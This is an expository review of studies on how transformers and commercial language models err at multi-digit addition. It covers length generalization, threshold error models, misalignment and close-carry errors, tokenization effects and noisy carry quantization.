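For sums of four three-digit numbers, changing the layout had less effect than in Shintani's experiments. Zhao and colleagues retrained models with the answer written backwards, with the input digits reversed, and with the answer's digits in two scrambled orders. Each time, the model learned the thousands digit first and the units digit last. Partway through training, it might therefore correctly start the answer to 811 + 856 + 239 + 313 = 2,219 with a 2, but get the units digit wrong in nine out of ten such sums. Random guessing would give that error rate, and always writing the same digit would give about the same.

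Removing part of the training signal changed the errors much more. When Zhao and colleagues stopped training the model on the thousands digit but kept everything else, its error rates on the hundreds, tens and units digits stayed near 90%. In a related experiment, they replaced the units digit of the training answers with random digits, and the model still learned the higher digits easily. Errors in one digit can therefore come from missing training data for another.

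Zhao and colleagues tested a milder shift on ten openly available language models, including some trained specially for mathematics. They added one to six quantities to each of 50 school word problems, and every model became less accurate as the problems grew. A common mistake was to leave out a quantity or count it twice, which a tester can check because the total is then wrong by exactly that quantity. With eight different quantities, 16 totals fit this pattern, so a few wrong answers could still match one by chance.

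## When do errors on longer numbers look random?

The rules described so far, such as truncation, come from models tested on longer sums that contained something unfamiliar, such as a thousands digit in a slot that had always held a zero. If training makes such features familiar, the remaining errors look more like noise. The main evidence for random errors comes from small transformers tested on 100-digit sums and from large language models whose accuracy falls smoothly with length.

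### From 40 digits to 100

In 2024 Yongchao Zhou and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained transformers with 25 million weights on 30 million sums of up to 40 digits. Their best model got more than 98% of 100-digit sums right, as they report in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*.

Their set-up makes longer sums look familiar to the model. All numbers are written in reverse, units first, and digits in the same column share a label. For example, with the digits in ordinary order, labels turn 42 + 39 = 81 into a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1. Each training sum took its labels from a random stretch of a list of 102 symbols, so all of them appeared in training even though no training number was longer than 40 digits. The model used FIRE, a relative positional encoding in which a small network turns the distance between two tokens, scaled by the length of the text so far, into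 a boost or penalty for attention. In training, the tokens also had randomly spaced position numbers from a range longer than any test sum.

Zhou and colleagues then looked at the wrong answers to 100-digit sums. The mistakes were spread about evenly across all positions when averaged over ten training runs. Two runs got almost every sum wrong, but in the others, over 90% of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit. Errors were about as common with a carry as without one. The researchers concluded that the FIRE models show no systematic error and suggested that the mistakes may come from "attention glitches", brief failures to look up the right token.

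Other set-ups in the same study produced systematic errors. Models with other encodings regularly failed to find the start or end of the sum and stopped too early. Models trained on 10-digit sums without labels often added digits from neighbouring columns when given 11-digit sums. Placing matching digits side by side didn't help, because the errors then moved to neighbouring positions in the answer.

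Chance during training had a large effect on accuracy. Ten FIRE models that differed only in their starting weights all added numbers of familiar length perfectly, but their scores on longer sums varied widely. When Zhou and colleagues combined three sets of starting weights with five orders of the training data, the order also mattered a lot, although some starting weights did well with every order. This variation is between models, so it doesn't show that any one model's errors are random.

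### What an even spread can hide

An average over several models can hide a pattern in each of them. If each of ten models made all its mistakes in a different block of ten digits, the average over 100 positions would be flat. Zhou and colleagues mention that some checkpoints (saved states of a model during training) tended to err at particular positions, so position partly predicts those checkpoints' errors.

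Even in a single model, evenly spread errors don't rule out a problem with carries, because carries occur all along a random sum. About 19% of columns add up to 9 or 10, near the threshold for a carry, so a 100-digit sum has about 19 of these columns. A model that made mistakes only next to them would still make evenly spread errors.

Comparing errors in digits with and without an incoming carry doesn't show whether the errors are random either. Suppose a model sometimes drops the carry from a column that adds up to 10 and equally often adds a false one from a column that adds up to 9. The two kinds of column are equally common, so half of the wrong digits would have an incoming carry and half would not, just as they would if the errors were random.

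The large share of wrong answers with only one wrong digit also fits both explanations. A lost carry often spoils just one digit, as when 147 + 255 gives 302. If instead every digit had the same small, independent chance of being wrong, 90% of the wrong answers from a model that got 81% of sums right would have a single wrong digit, as would 69% of those from a model that got half right.

To distinguish the explanations, one needs to know the size of each error and the sum of the column to the right of the wrong digit:

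| Measure | Mistakes fall at random | Mistakes only at close carries |
|---|---|---|
| Spread over positions | Even | Even |
| Wrong digits with an incoming carry | About half | About half |
| Column to the right adds up to 9 or 10 | 19% | 100% |
| Wrong digit is one away from the right one | 22% | 100% |

(The last row counts 0 and 9 as neighbours.) Zhou and colleagues report only the two measures for which both explanations predict the same result. They don't break the errors down by column sum, by the size of the error, or by how many columns a carry had to cross. Their evidence rules out truncation and a fault at one fixed position shared by all the models, but not a dependence on close carries.

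The size of an error wouldn't be enough to show that it came from a wrong carry. *The Shape of Addition* (2026), a study of sums of three numbers, infers from a digit that is one too low or too high that the model's carry was off by one. Errors that didn't come from the carry were scattered more widely in the model's internal representation. But *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, whose multiplication model's remaining errors were nearly all off by one unit, notes another possible cause. The model represents digits on a circle, so a small slip along the circle also gives a neighbouring digit. The column sums are therefore also needed, because a wrong carry should be most common next to close carries, while such a slip could happen in any column.

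### Attention glitches

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "attention glitch" in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*. They tested transformers on a very simple memory task that uses the instructions write, ignore and read. Each instruction is followed by a 0 or a 1, and after a read the model must repeat the digit that followed the most recent write. For example, after "write 1, ignore 0, ignore 0, read", the model should output 1.

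Liu and colleagues trained the models on sequences in which about 80% of the instructions were "ignore". The models seemed to learn the task perfectly when tested on new sequences of this kind. But they made occasional mistakes when 98% of the instructions were "ignore", which puts the last write far back, and also when only 10% were. The error rate varied greatly between training seeds and between stages of a single training run. An LSTM, an older type of network that updates a memory as it reads, made no mistakes in any of 100 runs.

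Liu and colleagues trained more than 10,000 transformers to look for a way to prevent these errors. Penalizing models for spreading their attention too widely cut errors by about a factor of ten on some tests. Only adding the rare kinds of sequence to the training data came close to eliminating them, and even then just 6 of 25 runs had no errors. Liu and colleagues suggest the errors may occur because attention becomes too diluted as the text gets longer, or because it concentrates on the wrong token.

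They call the errors sporadic and unpredictable, but also describe glitches as a "systematic failure mode" of transformers. Both descriptions can be true, because errors with a common cause can still be hard to predict individually. The share of "ignore" instructions affects how often the errors occur, so they are closer to the mixed case than to pure randomness.

A glitch in addition could also leave a recognizable pattern. If the model's attention settled on the next column, it would add the wrong pair of digits, and a tester could check whether the incorrect digit in the answer matches the sum of that pair. Zhou and colleagues offer glitches as a possible explanation for the errors they observed but don't test it. Even if glitches did cause the errors, the errors might not be random.

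### Small errors that cross a threshold

Raju and Netrapalli make a more quantitative argument for randomness in *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (ICML 2026). To write one digit of a sum, a model needs only two digits and a carry. They propose that it also gives a little attention to irrelevant tokens, which slightly disturbs the vector, or list of numbers, from which it chooses the next token. The disturbance changes the model's choice only if it exceeds some threshold.

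Let c be the length of the problem, such as the number of digits in each number to be added. The predicted share of correct answers is

accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²ᵅ)) / Γ(q/2)

where γ(x, y) is the integral of tˣ⁻¹e⁻ᵗ from t = 0 to y, and Γ(x) is the same integral from 0 to infinity. The formula rests on four assumptions:

- On a given task, the language model behaves like a small transformer that differs slightly from one that would always be right. This small transformer is the same at every length.
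- The model writes a wrong token exactly when the length of the error vector exceeds a threshold τ.
- The largest error vector in an answer has q components, which vary across problems according to a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance v.
- The variance grows with the length of the problem as v = σ²c²ᵅ.

The number r is qσ²/τ², so rc²ᵅ is the average squared error divided by the squared threshold. The exponent α depends on how the small errors combine. If 100 errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, and their total is typically about ten times as large as one of them, so α = ½. If they all point the same way, the total is 100 times as large, so α = 1. Raju and Netrapalli set α to 1, leaving r and q to fit for each model and task.

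With q = 2 the formula becomes much simpler:

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

The table compares it, for r = 0.0001, with a model in which each digit has an independent 0.46% chance of being wrong. That rate makes the two agree at 100 digits.

| Length | Threshold formula | Independent errors per digit |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |

Independent errors reduce accuracy steadily from the start. Under the threshold formula, accuracy stays nearly perfect for a while and then drops quickly, because the disturbances cause no errors until they are large enough.

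The randomness in this formula is variation from one problem to another. Raju and Netrapalli point out that their analysis does not involve sampling temperature, because it concerns the vector that the model computes before it samples a token. A model could fit the formula perfectly and still give the same wrong answer to a particular sum on every run. They also assume a normal distribution for simplicity. This distribution describes how the disturbance varies across problems, but some feature of the problem, such as its carries, might still predict the disturbance.

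### How well the formula fits

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on three reasoning models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. The eight tasks were reversing a list, applying a chain of linear formulas, choosing non-adjacent numbers with the largest sum, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, binary addition, multiplication, and decimal addition with and without a prescribed method. They used about 200,000 prompts, usually 200 for each model at each length, and counted an answer as correct only if it was entirely correct.

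The formula fitted most of the results well. For plain addition, the fitted values for Flash and DeepSeek imply that the average squared error reaches the squared threshold at about 16 digits, where accuracy is a little over 60%. But the formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on plain addition, where accuracy varied erratically with length. Raju and Netrapalli suggest that Pro may use different methods for numbers of different lengths, which would violate the formula's assumption that one small transformer describes its behaviour at every length.

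To test this, they gave the models a fixed procedure, which was to split each number into digits, reverse the lists, pair the digits, add each pair, work out the carries and put the answer back together. The prompt avoided the word "addition" to make the models less likely to use a method they had already learned. Pro's accuracy now followed the formula. The other two models also improved. Based on the fitted values, the average squared error reaches the squared threshold at about 24 digits for Flash and 32 for DeepSeek.

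Pro's recovery supports the idea that it had been switching methods, but besides changing the method, the new prompt separated the digits and made the model write out every intermediate step. Either of those changes could have made the errors more regular. A more direct test would be to compare the methods Pro used in its written reasoning for numbers of different lengths.

Another prompt gives some evidence that attention is involved. For multiplication, Raju and Netrapalli had Flash convert the numbers into polynomials, so that each digit came with a power of x marking its place, much like the labels in Zhou and colleagues' sums. Flash's fitted r fell from 0.022 to 0.0038, which raises the length at which the average squared error reaches the squared threshold from about 7 digits to 16. With this prompt, Flash also did better than Pro did with the ordinary one. This fits the idea that models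 have trouble finding the right digits, although here too the prompt changed the whole calculation as well as adding labels.

### What an accuracy curve can't show

A curve of accuracy against length, like a single accuracy score, shows how often a model errs but not which wrong answers it gives. Replacing each of Flash's wrong sums with the result of adding only the last three digits of each number would leave the fitted curve unchanged, but every error would then follow the truncation rule.

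Raju and Netrapalli's conference slides include an error that may be systematic. For 9,627,541,239 + 2,928,938,366, a model answered 12,556,479,065 instead of 12,556,479,605, swapping a 6 and a 0. If two different neighbouring digits were each replaced by a random wrong digit, they would end up swapped one time in 81. A single example proves little, but if many of the model's errors were swaps, chance could not explain them, and the accuracy curve would not show the pattern.

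The curve doesn't even show whether the small errors are correlated. Raju and Netrapalli found an average misfit over all tasks and models of 0.49 for both α = ½ and α = 1, and the lowest was 0.48, at α = 0.74. The fits are this close because a change in q can make up for a change in α. For example, with α = ½, q = 6 and r = 0.0092, the formula gives 96%, 63% and 22% at lengths of 50, 100 and 200. With α = 1, q = 2 and r = 0.0001, it gives 98%, 63% and 22%. Testing 200 problems per length would often be too few to tell the two apart.

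They prefer α = 1 because it gives smaller values of q, which they interpret as the number of plausible wrong tokens at each step. The fitted values make this interpretation doubtful. A binary digit has only one wrong value, yet q was between 5.2 and 9.5 for binary addition, compared with 1.5 for Flash and 2.3 for DeepSeek on plain decimal addition. Tokens that contain several digits, or errors in the intermediate steps, might explain part of this. On the chain of linear formulas, q was 13.9 for Flash, 2.8 for DeepSeek and 1.0 for Pro, although the possible wrong answers were the same for all three. Pro's value for addition with the prescribed method was 0.56, which has no clear meaning as a number of tokens.

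Other formulas fit such curves too. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, tested five models on letter replacement, addition and a multiplication task from quantum mechanics. Not every model did every task, so there were 19 curves of accuracy against length. In all of them, accuracy fell more sharply than it would with a constant, independent error rate per step. Four different formulas, each with two fitted numbers, described the results about equally well. They also built a model in which right and wrong digits influence each other at random. It reproduces the sharp drop without a threshold on accumulated attention errors, and they say the real mechanism remains open.

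Their tests included Gemini 2.5 Pro on addition, with ten sums in each prompt, and they describe the same kind of drop in all their curves. The model's erratic results in the other study may therefore depend on how the question is asked.

Hou and colleagues conclude that mistakes at different steps are correlated. This could explain the sharp drop in accuracy, but so could an error rate per digit that rises with the length of the problem, even if the mistakes within each answer are independent. In the worked example with q = 2, independent errors at rates of 0.04%, 0.46% and 0.75% per digit at lengths of 50, 100 and 200 would give the same accuracies as the threshold formula. Counting the wrong digits in each answer would help distinguish the two explanations. If the errors were independent, about 57% of the wrong answers at 200 digits would contain at least two wrong digits. Neither study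 reports such a count.

An apparent effect of length may also be an effect of carries. A longer sum has more columns, more carries and more close carries, so accuracy can fall smoothly with length even if only some of the columns cause trouble. To separate these causes, a tester can keep the length fixed and vary the number of close carries. Other work on addition suggests that this number would matter. Bie and colleagues find that failures at close carries are largely consistent with independent errors, and Bolton and colleagues cite a study of 10-digit sums in which errors were concentrated where the value carried in from all the columns to the right was close to a whole number.

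## What patterns appear in the addition errors of large commercial models?

The training data of commercial models are secret, so outside researchers can't be sure which sums are outside the training distribution and use length as a substitute. Length is an imperfect substitute because a developer can easily generate millions of 60-digit sums as training data. A model may therefore be familiar with sums of that length, even though any random one is almost certainly new to it.

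### Ten thousand sums for each model

Bie and colleagues at Google published their study of such sums in February 2026. For each length from 1 to 100 digits, they drew 100 pairs of random numbers of that length and gave every pair to each model with the prompt "What is A + B? Write just the answer." Other prompts they tried did not significantly improve accuracy. The models, from 2024 and 2025, were Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the openly available Gemma 3 27B. For comparison, they also tested a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that can run code.

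Every model that couldn't run code became much less accurate as the numbers grew, though the models sometimes did better on longer numbers than on shorter ones. Most already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. The version that could run code did much better because it usually wrote a short Python script. Its remaining mistakes came from not using the script or from miscopying the result.

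Their lenient rule for reading answers still counts "1 234" as wrong when the correct sum is 1,234, because of the space. Such formatting errors would mostly end up among the errors that no arithmetic rule explains.

### Three automatic tests

Bie and colleagues sorted the wrong answers with the misalignment and close-carry tests described earlier and a third test for overlong answers.

- **Misalignment:** the first six digits match a shifted sum. For 555,555 + 123,456, the correct sum is 679,011. Moving the first number one place to the left gives 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006, so a wrong answer that starts with 567900 counts as misaligned.
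- **Close carry:** the first wrong digit fits a carry lost at a column sum of 10 or wrongly added at a column sum of 9. An answer of 302 to 147 + 255 = 402 passes, because the 3 is one too low and the tens column adds up to 4 + 5 + 1 = 10.
- **Runaway:** the answer is at least 50% longer than the correct one. For a correct answer of 402, any answer with five or more digits passes. Some real cases ran to thousands of digits.

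An answer that passes more than one test goes into the first category it fits, in the order runaway, misalignment, close carry. The order makes little difference. Across all models, 8,081 answers passed only the misalignment test, 9,347 passed only the close-carry test, and 543 passed both.

| Model | Misalignment or close carry | Neither |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 7.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | 12.1% |
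| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 22.5% |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 39.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 44.4% |

Most of Claude's mistakes were close carries, while most of those by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were misalignments.

### Could chance produce these shares?

The chance rates given earlier are about 0.002% for misalignments and 2% for close carries. Even Gemma's 55.6% is far above the sum of the two. More than half of Claude's errors are close carries, which also rules out the stricter baseline, where the first wrong digit is always off by one in a random direction and 9.5% of errors would be close carries.

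The evidence for close carries is weaker for GPT-5. If more than half of its errors were misalignments, and misalignments and close carries together cover 62.9%, then close carries account for at most about 13%. That limit is well above 2% but not far above 9.5%.

The tests also check only part of each answer, whereas a full rule would predict every digit. The close-carry test stops at the first wrong digit, and the misalignment test stops after six digits. This limit matters little for close carries. On sums of 40 to 80 digits, many of the answers that were only a few digit changes from the correct one were close carries, so the rest of such an answer was usually right. Misaligned answers were mostly far from the correct sum, but that would be true whether the model completed the shifted sum correctly or went wrong after a few digits. In the second case, the shifted sum predicts only the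 beginning of the answer.

### What the tests leave unexplained

Some of the errors in the "Neither" column are runaway answers. Others fit none of the three tests but may still be systematic. Suppose a model adds the first 30 digits of two 60-digit numbers correctly, then misaligns the rest by one digit. The misalignment test would miss this because the first six digits are right, and the close-carry test would usually miss it too.

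Bie and colleagues would also have missed most truncation, because they didn't test for it. A model that kept only the last 20 digits of each number, for example, would write an answer that was too short and had the wrong leading digits. GPT-5's unexplained 37.1% could therefore include several further rules or none.

### Why GPT-5 does better at every third length

GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. Its tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so a 12-digit number becomes four three-digit tokens, while a 13-digit number has an additional one-digit token at the end. Bie and colleagues suggest that these shorter tokens make mistakes more likely.

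A test of the other models measured how strongly each one's rate of misalignment rose and fell with length at every possible period. GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 showed a clear peak at a period of three digits. OpenAI's published tokenizer groups digits in threes. Anthropic's token counter goes up by one for every three digits, which implies that Claude's tokenizer does the same. The Gemini models and Gemma, which appear to use one token per digit, showed no such peak.

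The size of the most common shift supports the same conclusion. It was three places for Claude and GPT-4o and one place for the Gemini models and Gemma, which is exactly one full token in each case. In every model but GPT-5, the first number nearly always moved to the left, as if it were the longer of the two. Bie and colleagues think this may reflect the habit of writing the longer number first.

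The models with one token per digit made more misalignment errors in total than those with three-digit tokens, so longer tokens may help keep numbers aligned, though they help less when a short token is present. The models also differ in many other ways, and a comparison of six can't isolate the effect of the tokenizer.

### An earlier experiment on tokens

A more direct test changes the tokens while keeping the model the same. Singh and Strouse (2024) did this in *Tokenization counts* by having March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 add numbers of seven to nine digits, with and without commas. Without commas, 8302080 is split into 830, 208 and 0. Adding commas changes the groups to 8, 302 and 080, which line up from the right, as in long addition.

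Writing the numbers with commas, which group the digits from the right, raised GPT-3.5's addition accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Other separators, such as # or $, worked about as well in the same places. Separators that grouped the digits from the left didn't help, although they added just as many tokens, so the improvement didn't come from giving the model more steps. When the problem had no commas, having the model first repeat it with commas restored nearly all of the lost accuracy.

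When the numbers were written without commas, GPT-3.5's errors were very regular. The model did well when the answer was as long as one of the inputs, but got only 8.25% right when a final carry made the answer longer than both. For example, in 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, the answer is split into the tokens 118, 315 and 36, so its first token corresponds to only the first two digits of each input. On 400 such problems, the model gave 365 wrong answers of the correct length, all with the first three digits right and the fourth wrong.

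Yet the value of the fourth digit was hard to predict. It was slightly more likely to be off by one than by some other amount, but Singh and Strouse describe the substitutions as haphazard. So one can predict that GPT-3.5 will get the fourth digit wrong, but not what it will write instead. Close carries differ in that one can predict where the model may fail and what it would write, but not whether it will fail.

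GPT-5's three-digit period more likely comes from the short tokens at the end of the inputs than from the extra digit in the sum. When two random numbers have the same length, their sum is one digit longer about 60% of the time, whatever that length is, so the extra digit can't by itself explain the period.

Nearly all of GPT-3.5's other mistakes were off by one. With commas in the numbers, it got 25 of 1,300 problems wrong, and 24 of those errors were off by one in the last digit of a token. The carry into that digit must come from the next token, so these may be early examples of errors at close carries, but Singh and Strouse didn't sort them by column sum. They found that accuracy was largely unrelated to the total number of carries. That is compatible with errors at close carries, because most carries aren't close.

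### Do close carries fail independently?

Bie and colleagues tested their formula (1 − p)ⁿ, in which each of n close carries fails independently with probability p, on problems with exactly 15 close carries. These problems typically had about 75 digits. The researchers kept only answers that were correct or whose first error was a close carry, and chose p for each model to match its error rate on these problems. They then counted how many close carries each model got right before its first failure.

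If the failures are independent, the chance of exactly i successes before the first failure is p(1 − p)ⁱ. This gives the following predictions for 15 close carries:

| p | All 15 right | First failure at the first close carry | First failure at the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 74% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 46% | 5.0% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 21% | 10.0% | 2.3% |

The test can detect some departures from independence. Suppose a model always got half of the problems right but had a 20% chance of failing at each close carry in the other half. It would get 52% of all problems right, the same as if p were 4.3% everywhere. But it would fail at the first close carry in 10% of problems instead of 4.3%.

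The observed counts were often close to the predictions, and closest for Gemma 3 27B. But several models failed at the last close carry less often than the formula predicts. Bie and colleagues link this to generally higher accuracy in the lowest digits. *The Shape of Addition* likewise found that errors in the units column of 10-digit sums followed a different pattern from those in the middle columns.

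So a close-carry error has a predictable place and a predictable size, but its occurrence is close to the flip of a biased coin.

The formula's good fit doesn't rule out some other feature that predicts which close carries fail. Suppose half of the close carries, scattered at random through the numbers, never failed and the other half failed with probability 2p. The position of the first failure would follow the same formula, because each close carry would still have an average failure rate of p.

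It is worth checking whether the carry has to cross from one token to the next, as in GPT-3.5's errors, and whether the column's own two digits add up to 9. *Number Cookbook* (2024) also points out that this sum of 9 is the only case where the carry depends on columns further right. In random sums, about 53% of close carries come from columns whose digits add up to 9, as in 4 + 5 + 1 = 10. In the rest, such as 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 or 6 + 4 = 10, the two digits alone decide the carry. If errors occurred only in the first group, a tester could rule out almost half of the suspected places. Bie and colleagues sorted errors by the column sum including the incoming carry, which mixes the two groups.

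### Gemini 2.5 Pro's uneven accuracy

Misalignment may help explain why Raju and Netrapalli's formula for accuracy failed for Gemini 2.5 Pro on plain addition. The formula assumes that small disturbances build up as the numbers grow, but a misaligned answer is usually wrong from its first digits. If Pro tended to line numbers up incorrectly at some lengths and not at others, its accuracy would jump around as Raju and Netrapalli observed.

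Their other result with Pro fits this idea. Accuracy became smooth when the prompt made the model split the numbers into digits and pair them up, which leaves little room for misalignment. But Gemini 2.5 Flash also shifted numbers by one place in Bie and colleagues' tests, and its accuracy on plain addition followed the formula. The two teams also used different prompts. The idea is therefore only a suggestion, but it could be tested by checking whether Pro's misalignments cluster at the lengths where its accuracy dips.

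### Swapping the numbers

Swapping the two numbers in a sum doesn't change any column sum or close carry. If the column sums alone determined which problems a model gets wrong, it would get both orders right or both wrong. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, EMNLP 2025) tested both orders on 50,000 pairs of numbers below 2⁶⁴ (about 18 quintillion). It covered only open Llama and Qwen models, so the results may not apply to commercial ones.

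Many sums came out right in one order and wrong in the other. At temperature 0, this happened with 7,442 pairs (14.9%) for Qwen2.5-7B and 13,324 (26.6%) for Llama-3.1-8B. Yan and colleagues conclude that the models' failures are systematic rather than random, but unrelated errors would produce similar numbers. Qwen got 83% of all sums right. If its results on the two orders were independent, it would get A + B right and B + A wrong in 0.83 × 0.17 = 14.1% of pairs. For Llama, which got 43.3% of sums right, the figure is 24.6%.

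These counts therefore give little evidence of a rule about order. They suggest that features shared by both orders, such as close carries, don't by themselves determine which sums the models get wrong. Qwen's count also drops from 7,442 to 3,402 when a sum must fail on all ten runs instead of at least five. This drop is unexplained, since repeated runs at temperature 0 should agree.

At temperature 0.7, Llama-3.3-70B failed all ten runs on 1,771 pairs, or 3.5%. Variation between runs would hardly ever produce that, so the outcome for these pairs must be largely fixed. They would be a good place to look for a rule behind the errors.

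### Renaming the digits

Yan and colleagues also replaced the digits with arbitrary symbols, so that 7 might become Y. This offers a way around the problem of unknown training data, because a model is unlikely to have practised addition with a code invented for the test. Accuracy collapsed in all the models, including the commercial ones:

| Model | Ordinary digits | Renamed digits |
|---|---|---|
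| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.81% | 7.51% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 94.88% | 14.21% |
| GPT-4o | 93.39% | 9.59% |

Yan and colleagues take this as evidence that the models match familiar digit patterns instead of applying a general rule for addition. The test also makes the task harder in other ways, because the model has to keep track of the code while adding, and the symbols may be split into tokens differently. Low accuracy also doesn't show what kind of errors the models made. A tester could translate the wrong answers back into digits and check them for close carries and misalignments. If both were common, the models would be using much the same faulty method with the new symbols.

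Yan and colleagues also report that accuracy often fell for numbers of 4 to 6 digits and recovered at 8 to 10, which they attribute to separate tricks for different lengths. This pattern barely appears in their detailed figures for Qwen2.5-7B, whose accuracy fell from 95.1% at four digits to 79.2% at nine, then stayed near 79% up to 13 digits. The clearest recovery, from 51.5% at 19 digits to 57.7% at 20, may come from the choice of numbers. Every 20-digit number below 2⁶⁴ starts with a 1, so the sum of two of them always starts with a 2 or a 3 and never gains an extra digit.

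### Newer models

Tests of models released in 2026 give less detail about errors. In August 2026, Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, compared GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on 44 kinds of number task, including arithmetic, comparisons and conversions between formats. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers on shorter inputs and on longer ones. (Ni calls these "in-domain" and "out-of-domain", but the labels can't refer to the models' actual training data, which is unknown.)

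| Model | Shorter inputs | Longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6% | 40.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3, minimal reasoning | 92.5% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 3, high reasoning | 86.4% | 85.0% |

Input length still matters a great deal, except when Gemini uses extended reasoning, which took about 21 times as many tokens. Bie and colleagues don't report how much their models reasoned before answering, so it isn't clear how many of the errors they classified would still occur with extended reasoning.

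Ni describes failures with numbers as systematic, in the sense that they have structural causes such as tokenization. The scores don't show whether a rule predicts the wrong answers, but they give a rough idea of how wrong those answers were. On the longer inputs, GPT-5.4 got 65.2% of individual digits right and Claude Opus 4.6 got 62.0%. If these are averages over answers, GPT-5.4's wrong answers had about 42% of their digits right and Claude's about 24%, compared with roughly 10% for random digits. A mixture of lost carries, which leave nearly every digit right, and misalignments, which leave few right, could produce such averages, but so could many other errors, especially across 44 different tasks.

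Sorting the addition errors of GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 with Bie and colleagues' three tests would require only a few thousand new sums.

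## Can random noise inside a model produce patterned errors?

Random noise can produce patterned errors if the model rounds a noisy quantity to a whole number. Suppose a model estimates the carry into a column as a decimal and rounds it down. If the true value is 1.40, noise of 0.05 in either direction doesn't change the result, because 1.35 and 1.45 both round down to 1. If the true value is 1.02, the same noise can lower the estimate to 0.97, which rounds down to 0, and the carry is lost. The noise is random, but the errors occur only when the true value is near a whole number, and they are off by one.

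Liuyuan Wen and colleagues at Nanjing University propose this mechanism in *The Shape of Addition* and call it noisy quantization. Like Raju and Netrapalli's formula, it explains errors as the result of small disturbances that cross a threshold. That formula predicts only a model's accuracy at each length, but noisy quantization also predicts which digits of a particular sum are at risk of error.

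### The carry potential

The carry potential of a column is the value that flows into it from all the columns to its right:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ is the sum in the column after that, and so on, all without carries. For 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11, so the potential of the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives the true carry, 1. The hundreds digit is then 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6, and the answer is 651.

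A quicker way to get the same number is to add the numbers formed by the digits to the right of the column and move the decimal point. In this example, 23 + 92 + 36 = 151, which becomes 1.51. For 147 + 255, 47 + 55 = 102, so the potential is 1.02 and the carry only just happens.

### Rounding a noisy estimate

Wen and colleagues assume that the model's estimate equals the true potential plus noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. Let d be the fractional part of the potential. The probability of a wrong carry is then

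Q(d/s) + Q((1 − d)/s)

where Q(x) is the chance that a normally distributed value lies more than x standard deviations above its mean. The first term is the chance of rounding down to a carry that is too small, and the second is the chance of reaching the next whole number and adding a false carry.

The table applies the formula to the hundreds digit of five sums, with s = 0.05.

| Sum | Potential | Predicted error rate |
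|---|---|---|
| 147 + 253 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 147 + 255 | 1.02 | 34% |
| 147 + 258 | 1.05 | 16% |
| 147 + 263 | 1.10 | 2% |
| 147 + 293 | 1.40 | almost 0% |

For any fractional part between 0.2 and 0.8, the formula predicts fewer than one error in 10,000. Plotted against the potential, the error rate rises steeply near whole numbers and is flat between them, a shape Wen and colleagues call a bathtub.

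In two-number addition, a carry is close when its potential is from 0.90 up to 1.10. Bie and colleagues' coin-flip formula gives every close carry the same chance of failing, while noisy quantization predicts far more failures at 1.00 than at 1.09.

Wen and colleagues used greedy decoding, so sampling adds no noise and the same sum should give the same answer every time. The noise is the gap between the model's estimate and the true potential, which varies from one problem to another in a way that nobody has explained. The errors are therefore mixed, because the potential predicts where they can occur and whether the digit will be too high or too low, but not which of the risky digits will be wrong.

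### How well the formula fits

Wen and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They stopped each answer at its first wrong digit, because one mistake can cause others. In a similar sum of three 12-digit numbers, a model wrote 1,315,289,000,060 instead of 1,315,288,899,060. The first wrong digit is the 9, which is one too high, but the three digits after it are wrong by other amounts. The potential there was 0.899, so the model seems to have added a false carry. (With s = 0.05, the formula gives this only a 2% chance.)

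The error rate did peak near whole numbers and fall midway between them. The best fit had an s of about 0.05 and an R² of 0.80. R² compares a curve with a flat line at the average. It is 1 for a perfect fit, 0 for a curve that fits no better than the flat line, and negative for one that fits worse.

The graph includes only off-by-one errors, so the fit can't show that most errors are off by one. But in a separate count, 657 of the 705 errors in the fifth digit of the answer (93%) were off by one.

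The same bathtub-shaped curve appeared in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, with R² of about 0.7, and in a small transformer that had only partly learned addition. The fitted noise rose from 0.05 for sums of three numbers to 0.12 for four and 0.25 for five. At 0.25, the formula predicts an error rate of about 5% even midway between whole numbers.

However, the fitted noise level doesn't agree well with the models' overall accuracy. Averaged over all fractional parts, the formula gives an error rate of about 0.8 × s, or 4% of digits when s is 0.05. Qwen3-4B got 13.7% of digits wrong. On 12-digit numbers, Qwen3-8B had the same fitted noise level but got only 6.7% wrong. Some of the extra errors may come from the first and last columns, where Wen and colleagues found a different pattern. The formula can't hold in the units column, because nothing lies to its right, which makes the potential exactly 0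 and the predicted error rate 50%.

### Looking only one column ahead

Baeumel and colleagues explain similar errors without a continuous potential. They propose that the model predicts each carry from only the two digits one column ahead, and guesses when they add up to 9.

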